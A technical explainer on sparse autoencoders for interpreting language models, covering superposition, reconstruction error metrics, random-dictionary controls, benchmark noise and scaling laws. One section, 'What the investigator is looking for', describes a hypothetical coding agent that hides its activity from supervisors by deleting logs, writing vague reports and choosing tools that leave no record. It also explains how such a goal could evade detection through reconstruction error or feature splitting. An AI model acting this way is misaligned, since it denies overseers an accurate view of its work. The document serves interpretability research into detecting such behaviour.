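# What sparse dictionaries miss and split in larger language models

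## What a sparse dictionary is and what an investigator wants from it

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers attach to a larger one to help interpret it. The larger network is usually a language model, which predicts the next piece of a text. At every step, its internal state is a list of hundreds or thousands of unlabelled numbers. The SAE rewrites that list as a sum of a few entries from a long learned dictionary. Many of these entries respond to something a person can name, such as a famous bridge, a legal citation or an error in code. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Part of its practical appeal is that when a model's behaviour looks harmless, its internal activity might still show whether something else is going on.

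### Activations and the residual stream

A language model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector. Most current models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention sublayer, which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP sublayer (for multilayer perceptron), a block of simple units called neurons that transforms the vector at each token separately. Neither sublayer replaces the vector it receives. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the arithmetic of one layer as two additions:

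$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + \text{attention output}, \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all earlier sublayers. An activation is the model's vector at one layer for one token. Researchers usually train SAEs on activations from the residual stream, though they also train them on the outputs of single sublayers.

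### More features than dimensions

Reading an activation neuron by neuron, the simplest approach, mostly fails in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation starts from the linear representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model represents a property of the text, such as "this is in French", as a direction in activation space, and an activation is roughly the sum of the directions of all the properties present, each scaled by its strength. A feature is a property that the model itself represents in this way.

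A 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions. A model can represent more features than that by letting some directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. Overlap causes interference, where a reading along one direction also picks up activity along the directions that overlap with it.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest possible case. Suppose the whole activation is a single number $h$, and the model must store two independent features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, each equal to 1 with probability $p$ and to 0 otherwise. It can store both as

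$$h = f_1 - f_2$$

To recover the features from $h$, we estimate $f_1$ as $h$ when $h$ is positive and 0 otherwise, and $f_2$ as $-h$ when $h$ is negative and 0 otherwise. This fails only when both features are present, because then $h = 0$ and both seem absent. The probability of that is $p^2$. If each feature occurs on one token in a hundred, the failure occurs on one token in ten thousand, and the estimates recover about 99% of the variance of each feature. The expected squared error is 0.0002, compared with 0.01 if the model stored $f_1$ perfectly and dropped $f_2$.

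This recovery depends on the ReLU, the step that discards negative values. A linear reading of $h$ recovers exactly half of each feature's variance, however rare the features become, because the other feature always contributes half of the variance of $h$.

Small networks, at least, do learn such arrangements in training. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained networks to compress 20 artificial features of declining importance into 5 numbers and then reconstruct them. When the features were always present, the networks kept the five most important and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, the networks stored more of them, at first in opposed pairs like $f_1 - f_2$ and later in more elaborate geometric patterns. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real models. Shi and colleagues also point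 out that a neuron with several meanings does not prove superposition. If two features lie along perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the neurons, every neuron responds to both even though the features don't overlap. Superposition in large models is therefore a well-motivated working assumption, and a dictionary relies on it.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

If activations are sums of a few directions out of a very large stock, one can try to learn the stock from examples. An SAE does this with two maps. The encoder takes an activation $x$, a vector of $n$ numbers, and computes $M$ numbers $z$, where $M$ is far larger than $n$. The decoder uses them to build an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the activation:

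$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ are what the SAE learns. The rule $\sigma$ sets most of the $M$ numbers to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in the space of activations, so $\hat{x}$ is a fixed offset plus a weighted sum of the few directions whose numbers survived. Training adjusts the SAE over a large sample of activations, often billions, to make the following loss small, while the language model itself stays frozen:

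$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(z)$$

The squared error penalises inaccurate reconstruction, $S(z)$ penalises using many entries at once, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second penalty relative to the first. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) stresses that the two aims conflict, since greater sparsity typically lowers fidelity for a given training method and dictionary size.

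Three versions of the rule $\sigma$ recur in the literature:

- The ReLU version sets negative scores to zero and uses the sum of the surviving values as its penalty (the L1 penalty).
- The TopK version, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, scaled up to GPT-4, keeps the $k$ largest scores on each token, sets the others to zero and needs no penalty.
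- The JumpReLU version, from Rajamanoharan and colleagues, learns a separate threshold for every entry, passes scores above it unchanged and penalises the number of active entries directly.

In all three, the encoder is just one linear map and one simple rule. Better solvers exist, but Bricken and colleagues worried that a strong solver might extract features the model itself cannot access. An encoder that resembles the model's own MLP sublayers carries less of that risk. The argument is plausible, but Shi and colleagues note that its later proponents did not test it empirically.

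A latent is one entry of the dictionary, with its own direction and its own activity on each token. Many papers, including those of Bricken and colleagues, call latents "features", which assumes that each latent matches something the model represents, though an investigator has to check this. Shi and colleagues keep the two terms separate, following *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), an open collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. The width of a dictionary is its number of latents, $M$, and its L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. The reconstruction error is the vector $x - \hat{x}$, the part of the activation that the dictionary did not rebuild. Papers commonly summarize it over many tokens as the share of variance unexplained or as the damage to the model's predictions.

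A transcoder, which Dunefsky and colleagues studied, has the same two maps as an SAE, but it takes in the input of an MLP sublayer and learns to produce that sublayer's output. It therefore rebuilds a computation rather than an activation. This makes cause and effect easier to trace, because the direct effect of an early latent on a later one is the early latent's activity on the given text multiplied by a fixed number that depends only on the weights.

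### A reconstruction by hand

Suppose an activation has three numbers, $x = (2,\ 3,\ 0.4)$, and a dictionary has four latents. Let the encoder and decoder offsets be zero for now, and let the encoder score each latent by the dot product of its direction with $x$.

| Latent | Direction | Score | JumpReLU, threshold 0.5 | ReLU, offset −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 3 | 3 | 2.5 |
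| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, −0.6, −0.8) | −2.12 | 0 | 0 |

With a JumpReLU rule, latents 1 and 2 are active. The decoder adds two times the first direction and three times the second, which gives $\hat{x} = (2, 3, 0)$. The reconstruction error is

$$x - \hat{x} = (0,\ 0,\ 0.4)$$

and its squared length is 0.16. A TopK rule with $k = 2$ gives the same result.

The plain ReLU does worse on this activation. To keep latent 3 at zero, its encoder needs a negative offset, here −0.5, which also lowers the two latents that should be active. The rebuilt vector is then (1.5, 2.5, 0), the error is (0.5, 0.5, 0.4) and the squared length of the error rises to 0.66. Rajamanoharan and colleagues designed the separate threshold to avoid this underestimate. The L1 penalty makes the underestimate worse because it penalizes the size of the values as well as their number.

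The remaining 0.4 may be noise, a faint presence of whatever latent 3 stands for that the threshold cut off, or part of a feature for which the dictionary has no latent. We can't determine which from the error vector alone. The size of the error is also a poor guide to its importance. Here the error accounts for about 1% of the squared length of the activation, but if a later layer multiplies the third number by 10 and the first by 1, it receives 4 from the error and 2 from latent 1.

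### From one-layer models to production models

In 2021, Yun and colleagues applied sparse dictionary learning to all the residual stream layers of a language model at once, as *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) notes. Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs mainly on the residual streams of two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, whose activations have 512 and 1,024 numbers. GPT-4 wrote a description of each latent from text samples, and a model then predicted the latent's activity on other samples from the description alone. The predictions fitted better for latents than for neurons or directions found by older statistical methods, but the advantage shrank in the later layers and nearly vanished in the last. In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072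 latents on 8 billion activations from a one-layer model with 512 neurons.

It was unclear at the time whether the method would work on large models, but within a year researchers had a partial answer. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied SAEs with up to 34 million latents to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token. Roughly 65% of the latents in the widest dictionary never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, so its width is a poor guide to how many properties it captured. Gao and colleagues reached 16 million latents on GPT-4 with only 7% of them dead. Few people outside the large laboratories can afford such training runs, and most rely on open collections of trained SAEs. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's most recent collection,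 which covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models up to 27 billion parameters.

### What the investigator is looking for

Google DeepMind (2025) presented that collection as a way to study, among other things, discrepancies between the reasoning a model communicates and its internal state. Bricken and colleagues had earlier written that a good dictionary could be used to watch for a particular feature, to change a network's behaviour by changing the feature's value, and to show that the network relies on a property when it produces an output. An incomplete dictionary can serve all of these purposes if it contains the relevant latent.

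An investigator needs far more from a dictionary to rule something out. In a post about their 2023 paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models*, Cunningham and colleagues described a remote goal they called "enumerative safety", which means understanding the full set of computations a model applies and so being able to guarantee that it cannot, for example, deceive. Templeton and colleagues said that the set of features in their own dictionaries was incomplete and that they had no rigorous way to test whether it captured the model's computations faithfully.

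An investigator with a large model and a dictionary for it may want to know whether a goal the model pursues would show up in the dictionary. The investigator is looking for goal-relevant computation, the internal processing that makes a model pursue one outcome over another across situations. For example, a coding agent might tend to keep its supervisors uninformed. In one task it deletes a log file, in another it writes a vague status report, and in a third it picks the tool that leaves no record. These actions have little in common on the surface, and only the outcome they favour makes them instances of one goal.

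A latent that responds to text about deceit therefore does not by itself show that the model deceives. Templeton and colleagues found latents for deception and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet, and changing their values changed what the model wrote. But they warned against reading much into the existence of these latents, because knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. The processing behind the agent's habit might involve none of the latents with alarming labels.

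The investigator could miss the goal in two ways. It could lie in the reconstruction error, like the 0.4 above, so that no list of active latents includes it even though it is present in the activation and later layers may use it strongly. Or it could be spread over many latents with innocent descriptions, so that one seems to concern file deletion, another the wording of reports and another the choice of tools, while none represents the goal itself. Fixing one problem may worsen the other, because a wider dictionary generally leaves a smaller error but also tends to break concepts into narrower latents (feature splitting).

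## Measuring how much of a model's activity the dictionary misses

There are two main ways to measure how much a dictionary misses. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the share of the variance in the activations that the dictionary does not reconstruct. The loss recovered compares the model's predictions before and after the reconstructed activations replace the originals. Both measures depend on the layer, the text and the number of active latents. These vary between papers, so published figures are rarely directly comparable.

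### Choosing the layer, the text and the sparsity

The investigator first picks a layer. Templeton and colleagues chose the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, where they expected to find abstract features. Gao and colleagues chose a layer five sixths of the way through GPT-4, which they expected to contain many features without being specialised for predicting the next token. The investigator also picks a place within the layer. Lieberum and colleagues found roughly the same FVU for the residual stream as for the outputs of attention and MLP sublayers, but errors in the residual stream damaged the model's predictions more. They conjecture that this is because the residual stream carries all earlier layers' work to later layers, while one sublayer's output is usually a small part of it. Open SAE collections also limit the choice. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, McDougall and colleagues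 offer residual stream SAEs at every layer, but million-latent ones only at layers 16, 31, 40 and 53.

SAEs are usually tested on text similar to their training data. Lieberum and colleagues, for instance, used 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens drawn from the training distribution. This gives a favourable estimate for anyone studying more specialised text. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared SAEs trained on a single domain with Gemma Scope's general-purpose SAEs, on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The specialised SAEs explained about 15 to 20% more variance at every L0. Someone investigating a coding agent should therefore measure the error on that agent's transcripts, because a figure measured on web pages may be too optimistic.

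Measurements of how much a dictionary misses should exclude early tokens. Lieberum and colleagues found that SAEs reconstruct these tokens more easily, so including them makes a dictionary look better. For this reason, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, took 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and kept only the tokens after position 200, about 247,000 activations. Gao and colleagues used contexts of 64 tokens in all their experiments, so every activation behind their GPT-4 figures came from a position that Engels and colleagues would have discarded. Most researchers also exclude the special tokens that mark the start, end or padding of a sequence.

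The last choice is L0, because a dictionary can reach a low error by using many active latents. *Gemma-4-E2B SAE Atlas*, an unreviewed set of SAEs on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, includes one with 49,152 latents that explains 97% of the variance at layer 8 of a small Gemma 4 model. That SAE averages 1,151 active latents per token, while each activation has only 1,536 numbers. Any 1,536 linearly independent directions can rebuild every possible activation exactly, whether or not they mean anything, so the 97% is weak evidence that the dictionary found features. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could also rebuild everything with one active latent per token, by having a latent for every possible activation. An error figure should therefore be reported with both the width and the L0.

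Researchers can set L0 directly with a TopK rule, but with JumpReLU SAEs they control it through a training penalty. Lieberum and colleagues trained several JumpReLU SAEs with different sparsity penalties and plotted the error of each against its L0. McDougall and colleagues instead chose a target L0, such as 10, 50 or 150 active latents, and penalised the squared distance from it.

### The fraction of variance unexplained

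Let $\bar{x}$ be the average activation over all the test tokens. The FVU is the mean squared length of the reconstruction error, divided by the mean squared distance of the activations from their average:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means the dictionary does no better than always predicting the average activation. Many papers report the explained variance, which is 1 minus the FVU.

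Take four tokens, with activations of two numbers each and an average of (2, 1). All the numbers are invented.

| Token | Activation | Rebuilt activation | Squared error | Squared distance from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 3) | (2, 2) | 1 | 4 |
| B | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 | 4 |
| C | (4, 1) | (3, 1) | 1 | 4 |
| D | (2, −1) | (2, −1) | 0 | 4 |

The mean squared error is 0.5 and the mean squared distance from the mean activation is 4, so the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is 0.5/4 = 12.5%. The dictionary explains the other 87.5%.

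Small changes to the formula change this number, even for the same dictionary. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) uses the variance of the error in the numerator, which leaves out any error that is the same on every token. Here the average error is (0.25, 0.25), with a squared length of 0.125, so leaving it out lowers the result to 0.375/4, or 9.4%. With the original numerator, someone who forgets to subtract the average activation in the denominator divides by 9, the mean squared length of the activations, and gets 5.6%.

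Papers also weight tokens differently. Gao and colleagues rescale every activation to length 1 before they compute errors, so each token has a similar weight. Lieberum and colleagues divide all activations by the same number, which doesn't change the FVU, so tokens with longer activations count for more. A normalised error from GPT-4 and an FVU from Gemma 2 are therefore slightly different quantities.

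For someone looking for a rare behaviour, the more serious limitation is that the FVU is an average. Suppose a dictionary misses 10% of the variance on ordinary tokens, but on one token in a thousand it does no better than predicting the average activation. If the variance is the same in both groups, the overall FVU is 10.09%. The increase is easy to miss, though the dictionary explains none of the variance on the tokens that may matter. Computing the FVU separately on the tokens of interest, from their squared errors and with the same denominator throughout, avoids this problem.

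### Splicing the rebuilt activation into the model

The FVU counts all errors of the same length as equal, even if they affect later layers differently. To account for these effects, the investigator runs the model on the test text, replaces each activation at the chosen layer with its rebuilt version, and lets the remaining layers run as usual. The investigator then records the cross-entropy loss, which is the average, over all tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better prediction.

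A rise in loss is hard to interpret without a scale, so researchers often compare it with the loss after destroying the activation altogether:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{spliced}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{original}}$ is the loss of the unmodified model, $L_{\text{spliced}}$ is the loss when the rebuilt activation replaces the original, and $L_{\text{ablated}}$ is the loss when a fixed vector replaces every activation. That vector can be all zeros (zero ablation) or the average activation (mean ablation), and the choice changes the score.

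Suppose that the original loss is 2.0, that zero ablation raises it to 12.0 and that mean ablation raises it to 6.0. A dictionary with a spliced loss of 2.4 then gets

$$\frac{12.0 - 2.4}{12.0 - 2.0} = 96\% \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{6.0 - 2.4}{6.0 - 2.0} = 90\%$$

A much worse dictionary, with a spliced loss of 4.0, scores 80% against zero ablation and 50% against mean ablation. Gao and colleagues object to the zero reference because zeroing the residual stream causes such a high loss that even a very poor reconstruction scores well.

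Mean ablation has its own problem, which is that it makes scores hard to compare across sites. Replacing one MLP sublayer's output with its mean raises the loss only a little, so even a small dictionary error can lower the loss recovered substantially. If mean ablation raises the loss from 2.0 to 2.1, and a dictionary for that output raises it to 2.02, the loss recovered is 80%. The residual stream dictionary above scored 90% but raised the loss by 0.4, twenty times as much. Lieberum and colleagues report the rise in loss itself, which needs no ablation baseline.

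Gao and colleagues propose measuring the loss in terms of training compute. The developer finds how much compute a model of the same family, trained from scratch, needs to reach the spliced loss, and expresses it as a share of the original model's training compute. Suppose that in some family every halving of the compute raises the loss by 0.1. The rise of 0.4 in the example then equals four halvings, so the spliced model predicts about as well as a model trained with one sixteenth of the compute. The dictionary that recovered 96% of the loss against zero ablation therefore scores only about 6% on this scale.

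The real figures for GPT-4 differ just as sharply. With the 16-million-latent dictionary in place, the loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Gao and colleagues report that the same dictionary scores 98.2% against zero ablation. The compute figure better shows how much the dictionary degrades the model, but outsiders usually can't calculate it because they don't know how loss depends on compute in a commercial model family. It also reflects only average loss, so GPT-4 with the dictionary and a model trained with a tenth of the compute may fail on quite different texts.

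Average loss can also hide changes, because splicing may improve the prediction on some tokens and worsen it on others, and these effects can cancel out. Gao and colleagues also consider the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares all of the model's next-token probabilities before and after splicing. It is never negative on any token, so changes on different tokens cannot cancel out.

The FVU predicts the damage from splicing fairly well within one series of TopK dictionaries with the same L0, where Gao and colleagues found a clean power law between squared error and the rise in loss. It doesn't predict the damage well across designs, since TopK dictionaries did less damage than dictionaries with other activation rules at the same squared error. McDougall and colleagues further trained a few of their SAEs to keep the model's predictions unchanged, using a loss that combines squared error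 with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Low damage from splicing in these SAEs partly reflects that training, so the investigator should look at the FVU as well.

### Published figures

The table lists error figures whose sources give the model, layer and width. Each FVU value is 1 minus the published explained variance.

| Model | Layer | Width | L0 | Published error | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
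| Claude 3 Sonnet | middle | 1, 4 and 34 million | under 300 | FVU at most 35% | Templeton and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | five sixths through | 16 million | fixed by TopK | loss equal to 10% of pretraining compute | Gao and colleagues |
| Gemma 2 2B | 12 of 26 | 73,728 | 160 | FVU 14.8% | Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* |
| Gemma 2 2B | 19 of 26 | 73,728 | 160 | FVU 11.3% | Korznikov and colleagues |
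| Gemma 4 E2B | 8 | 49,152 | 1,151 | FVU 2.8% | *Gemma-4-E2B SAE Atlas* |

Gemma 2's better figures are only weak evidence that its SAEs are better than Claude 3 Sonnet's. The models differ greatly in size, and Gao and colleagues found that larger models need wider dictionaries to reach the same error with a fixed number of active latents. The figure for Claude 3 Sonnet is also only a bound. Templeton and colleagues give it for all three widths together, so it doesn't show how much the 32-fold increase in width helped.

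None of the rows covers a commercial model released in 2025 or 2026. Outsiders can't fill the gap, because the procedure needs the model's activations, which developers of closed models don't release. For Gemma 3, an open model, McDougall and colleagues released the weights of their SAEs along with evaluations, and anyone with enough hardware can run the procedure on them. It is uncertain how many more such collections will appear. In Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team behind the collection said it had given fundamental research on tools like SAEs a lower priority.

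### Three quantities called dark matter

Researchers often call what a dictionary leaves out its dark matter, but they use the term in three ways. Engels and colleagues define it as the unexplained variance in activations, which is the FVU. Others mean the influence that passes through error nodes in a diagram of how a model reached an output. In these diagrams, nodes represent latents or the reconstruction error at a given place, and arrows show how much the nodes influence one another. A third usage refers to the prompts for which a researcher can't find a satisfying explanation of the output.

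These quantities have different denominators. The FVU is a share of variance over many tokens. Influence through error nodes is a share of the causal influence on one output, usually on one prompt. The share of explained prompts is a fraction of the prompts the researcher picked, and it also depends on what the researcher accepts as an explanation.

The hand-worked reconstruction, with its error of (0, 0, 0.4), shows how far the first two measures can differ. The error was about 1% of the activation's squared length, but the later layer that magnified it received 4 from the error and 2 from latent 1. If that layer ignores the activation's second number, two thirds of the influence passes through the error node. If it ignores the third number instead, none does. The FVU is the same in both cases because it depends only on the activation and its reconstruction.

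The share of influence carried by error nodes also doesn't determine how many prompts a researcher can explain. Suppose error nodes carry 20% of the influence on each of ten prompts. A researcher may find all ten explanations satisfying, or none of them, depending on whether the missing fifth contains a step essential to the explanation. If error nodes instead carry none of the influence on eight prompts and all of it on the other two, the average is still 20%, but the researcher can explain at most eight prompts. A dictionary with a latent for every possible activation would reduce both the FVU and the influence of error nodes to zero, but it would explain nothing, since its latents would have no structure a person could describe.

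A reader who sees that a dictionary has "20% dark matter" therefore needs to know which quantity the figure refers to. No conversion factor exists between the three quantities, and the third can get worse while the other two improve.

### Scores that random dictionaries reach

The FVU compares a dictionary with the average activation, which is an easy baseline to beat. Korznikov and colleagues tried a harder one. They trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B while keeping part of each SAE at or near its random starting values, and compared them with fully trained SAEs of the same width. They used three such controls:

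- **Frozen decoder:** the directions of the latents stay random, and only the encoder learns when to use them.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions may move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.
- **Frozen encoder:** the directions that the encoder looks for stay random, while the thresholds and the decoder learn.

The results below are for BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents per token over a batch instead of the number on each token. This average, called L0, is 160 in all the results. Probing accuracy measures how well the single best latent distinguishes texts with a property, such as being a positive review, from texts without it. The editing score measures whether changing latents can make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French.

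| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The gap was also small on automated interpretability, where a model predicts a latent's activity from a written description. The predictions were right 88% of the time for the soft-frozen decoder and 90% for the trained SAE.

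Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their controls match trained SAEs, and that high scores therefore don't guarantee that an SAE found the model's features. From the table, the conclusion about high scores seems right to me, but "match" is too strong.

In tests on three layers of two models, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than the controls in all 30 comparisons. They also outperformed the controls in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

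The soft-frozen decoder is also not fully random. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, so it can turn by about 37 degrees. That is enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to the starting point, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. A soft-frozen latent can therefore learn a good deal about a feature. The frozen decoder is the cleaner control. At the same width and L0, its random directions explain 57% of the variance, which is the baseline for judging the trained SAE's 85%.

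A low FVU doesn't mean that the latents match features. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial 100-dimensional activations, each the sum of about 20 of 3,200 features. The SAEs had the right width and L0. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four kinds of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. The TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7 to 9%, mostly the most common ones. TopK's advantage didn't carry over to Gemma 2, where its frozen controls again came close to the trained SAE.

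### Which metrics can tell two dictionaries apart

Even a fair control is of little use if the score is too noisy. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six evaluations from SAEBench, the standard test suite for SAEs. He first ran each evaluation five times on one Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents, changing only the random seed. From the standard deviation $s$ of the five scores he calculated how far apart two single runs must be before the difference is unlikely to be noise:

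$$|\Delta|^{*} \approx 3.93\, s$$

| Metric | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing, one latent, 113 datasets (sae-probes) | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Probing, one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The thresholds come from a different SAE, so they are only a rough guide to the random controls. The 0.02 gap in automated interpretability is only slightly above the 0.016 threshold, so it may be real, but one run is weak evidence. The probing gap between the trained SAE (0.721) and the frozen decoder (0.692) is below the 0.035 threshold, so a single run of the five-dataset version couldn't establish it.

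The last two metrics in the table had worse problems than noise. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has learned a false association, such as that all doctors are men, and measures how much of the association disappears when the researcher switches off the latents linked to gender. Targeted probe perturbation switches off the latents linked to one class and checks whether only that class's classifier becomes less accurate. When Chanin applied both with 500 latents to SAEs at successive stages of training, the scores fell as training went on, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. In a second test, on artificial activations with known features, a perfect dictionary scored lower on spurious correlation removal than 11 of 35 trained SAEs, even at the standard setting of 10 latents. Chanin recommends against using either metric.

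Probing worked better. On the artificial data, its scores rose with the quality of the dictionary, and the version with 113 datasets was the most reliable metric outside reconstruction. But probing scores can saturate. With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99 on the simplest probing task, even though the average similarity between their directions and the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

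Mean squared error separated the SAEs more clearly and consistently than any other metric. When Chanin compared four similar SAEs, each trained from three random seeds, only 7 of 34 metrics showed a difference between the designs that he could confidently distinguish from chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. The FVU at equal width and L0 is therefore the most dependable score for choosing between two dictionaries for the same layer. However, it is a poor guide to the latents themselves. On the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues, SAEs with the same explained variance recovered anywhere from 7 to 43% of the features. Chanin also used artificial data for his tests with known features, and he cautions that even a metric that passes them may be biased on a real language model, whose true features are unknown.

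## Estimating what a wider dictionary would recover

The FVU describes one dictionary at one width. If it is too high, an investigator wants to know whether a wider dictionary would fix the problem and how much compute that would take. A scaling law, a formula fitted to the errors of many dictionaries, forecasts the average error. It doesn't predict whether a wider dictionary would recover a particular concept, which depends on how often the concept occurs and whether other features take up the latents the concept would need.

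### A formula for the error

Gao and colleagues trained TopK dictionaries of many widths on GPT-4's activations until the error stopped improving, and fitted one formula to the results. With $n$ for the width and $k$ for the number of latents active on each token, the formula is

$$L(n,k) = A(k)\,n^{-\alpha(k)} + B(k)$$

The error $L$ is a share of variance, like the FVU. The term $A(k)\,n^{-\alpha(k)}$ shrinks as the dictionary widens. $A(k)$ sets its size, and the width exponent $\alpha(k)$ sets how fast it shrinks. $B(k)$ is the error floor, the error that would remain, according to the formula, however wide the dictionary became. For GPT-4 the fit gave

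$$A(k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26 \ln k}, \qquad \alpha(k) = 0.017 + 0.042 \ln k, \qquad B(k) = e^{-1.32 - 0.085 \ln k}$$

With 32 active latents, $A$ is 1.493, $\alpha$ is 0.1626 and $B$ is 0.199. A dictionary of 1,048,576 latents should then have an error of

$$1.493 \times 1{,}048{,}576^{-0.1626} + 0.199 = 0.157 + 0.199 = 0.356$$

The table repeats this calculation for other widths and for 128 active latents, where the floor is 0.177.

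| Latents | Shrinking part, $k=32$ | Total error, $k=32$ | Shrinking part, $k=128$ | Total error, $k=128$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.220 | 0.419 | 0.159 | 0.336 |
| 1.05 million | 0.157 | 0.356 | 0.100 | 0.277 |
| 16.8 million | 0.100 | 0.299 | 0.054 | 0.231 |
| 1.07 billion | 0.051 | 0.250 | 0.022 | 0.199 |

At 32 active latents, a dictionary of a billion latents would still miss a quarter of the variance, and the floor would make up four fifths of that. Halving the missed variance above the floor requires a dictionary $2^{1/\alpha(k)}$ times as wide, which is 71 times at 32 active latents and 23 times at 128.

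Raising $k$ reduces error much more than raising $n$ by the same factor. A dictionary of 1.05 million latents with 128 active has a lower error than one of 16.8 million with 32 active. But the investigator then has four times as many active latents to read on every token, and the formula holds only while $k$ is small compared with the length of the activation. In GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 numbers, the trends bent sharply at 512 active latents, and many latents became active on a large share of tokens.

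Dictionaries for text embeddings, which are vectors that summarise a whole text, follow a similar pattern. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports width exponents of 0.12 to 0.18, rising with $k$. The GPT-4 formula gives 0.13 to 0.19 as $k$ goes from 16 to 64. The two ranges are only roughly comparable because the embedding fit has no floor, which lowers its exponent.

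### What an extrapolated floor shows

Gao and colleagues did not expect the error to level off above zero, since an infinitely wide dictionary could leave no error. The constant $B(k)$ therefore can't be right for arbitrarily wide dictionaries, but they kept it because the formula fitted substantially worse without it.

Their explanation is that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, and that a dictionary recovers the less structured ones more slowly as it widens. As an extreme case, they trained dictionaries on Gaussian noise, with 768 random numbers per activation. The width exponent was about 0.04, compared with about 0.26 for activations of the same length from GPT-2 small. Halving the error would take a dictionary 14 times as wide for GPT-2 small and 34 million times as wide for the noise.

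An error component that shrinks this slowly looks much like a floor. If noise accounts for an error of 0.20 at 16,000 latents and shrinks with an exponent of 0.04, it would still account for 0.15 at 16 million latents. A wide enough dictionary would eventually remove the noise, but it would be too large for any laboratory to build.

A floor is also hard to establish from the data, because formulas with and without one can agree closely over the widths that researchers can train. A plain power law through the table's errors for 32 active latents at 131,072 and 1.05 million latents has an exponent of 0.078. At 16.8 million latents it predicts an error of 0.286, while the formula with a floor predicts 0.299. The predictions differ substantially only at a billion latents, where they are 0.207 and 0.250. Telling the two formulas apart would require very wide dictionaries trained until the error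 stops improving. Gao and colleagues lacked the compute to do this for their 16-million-latent dictionary, so they couldn't include it in the consistent series.

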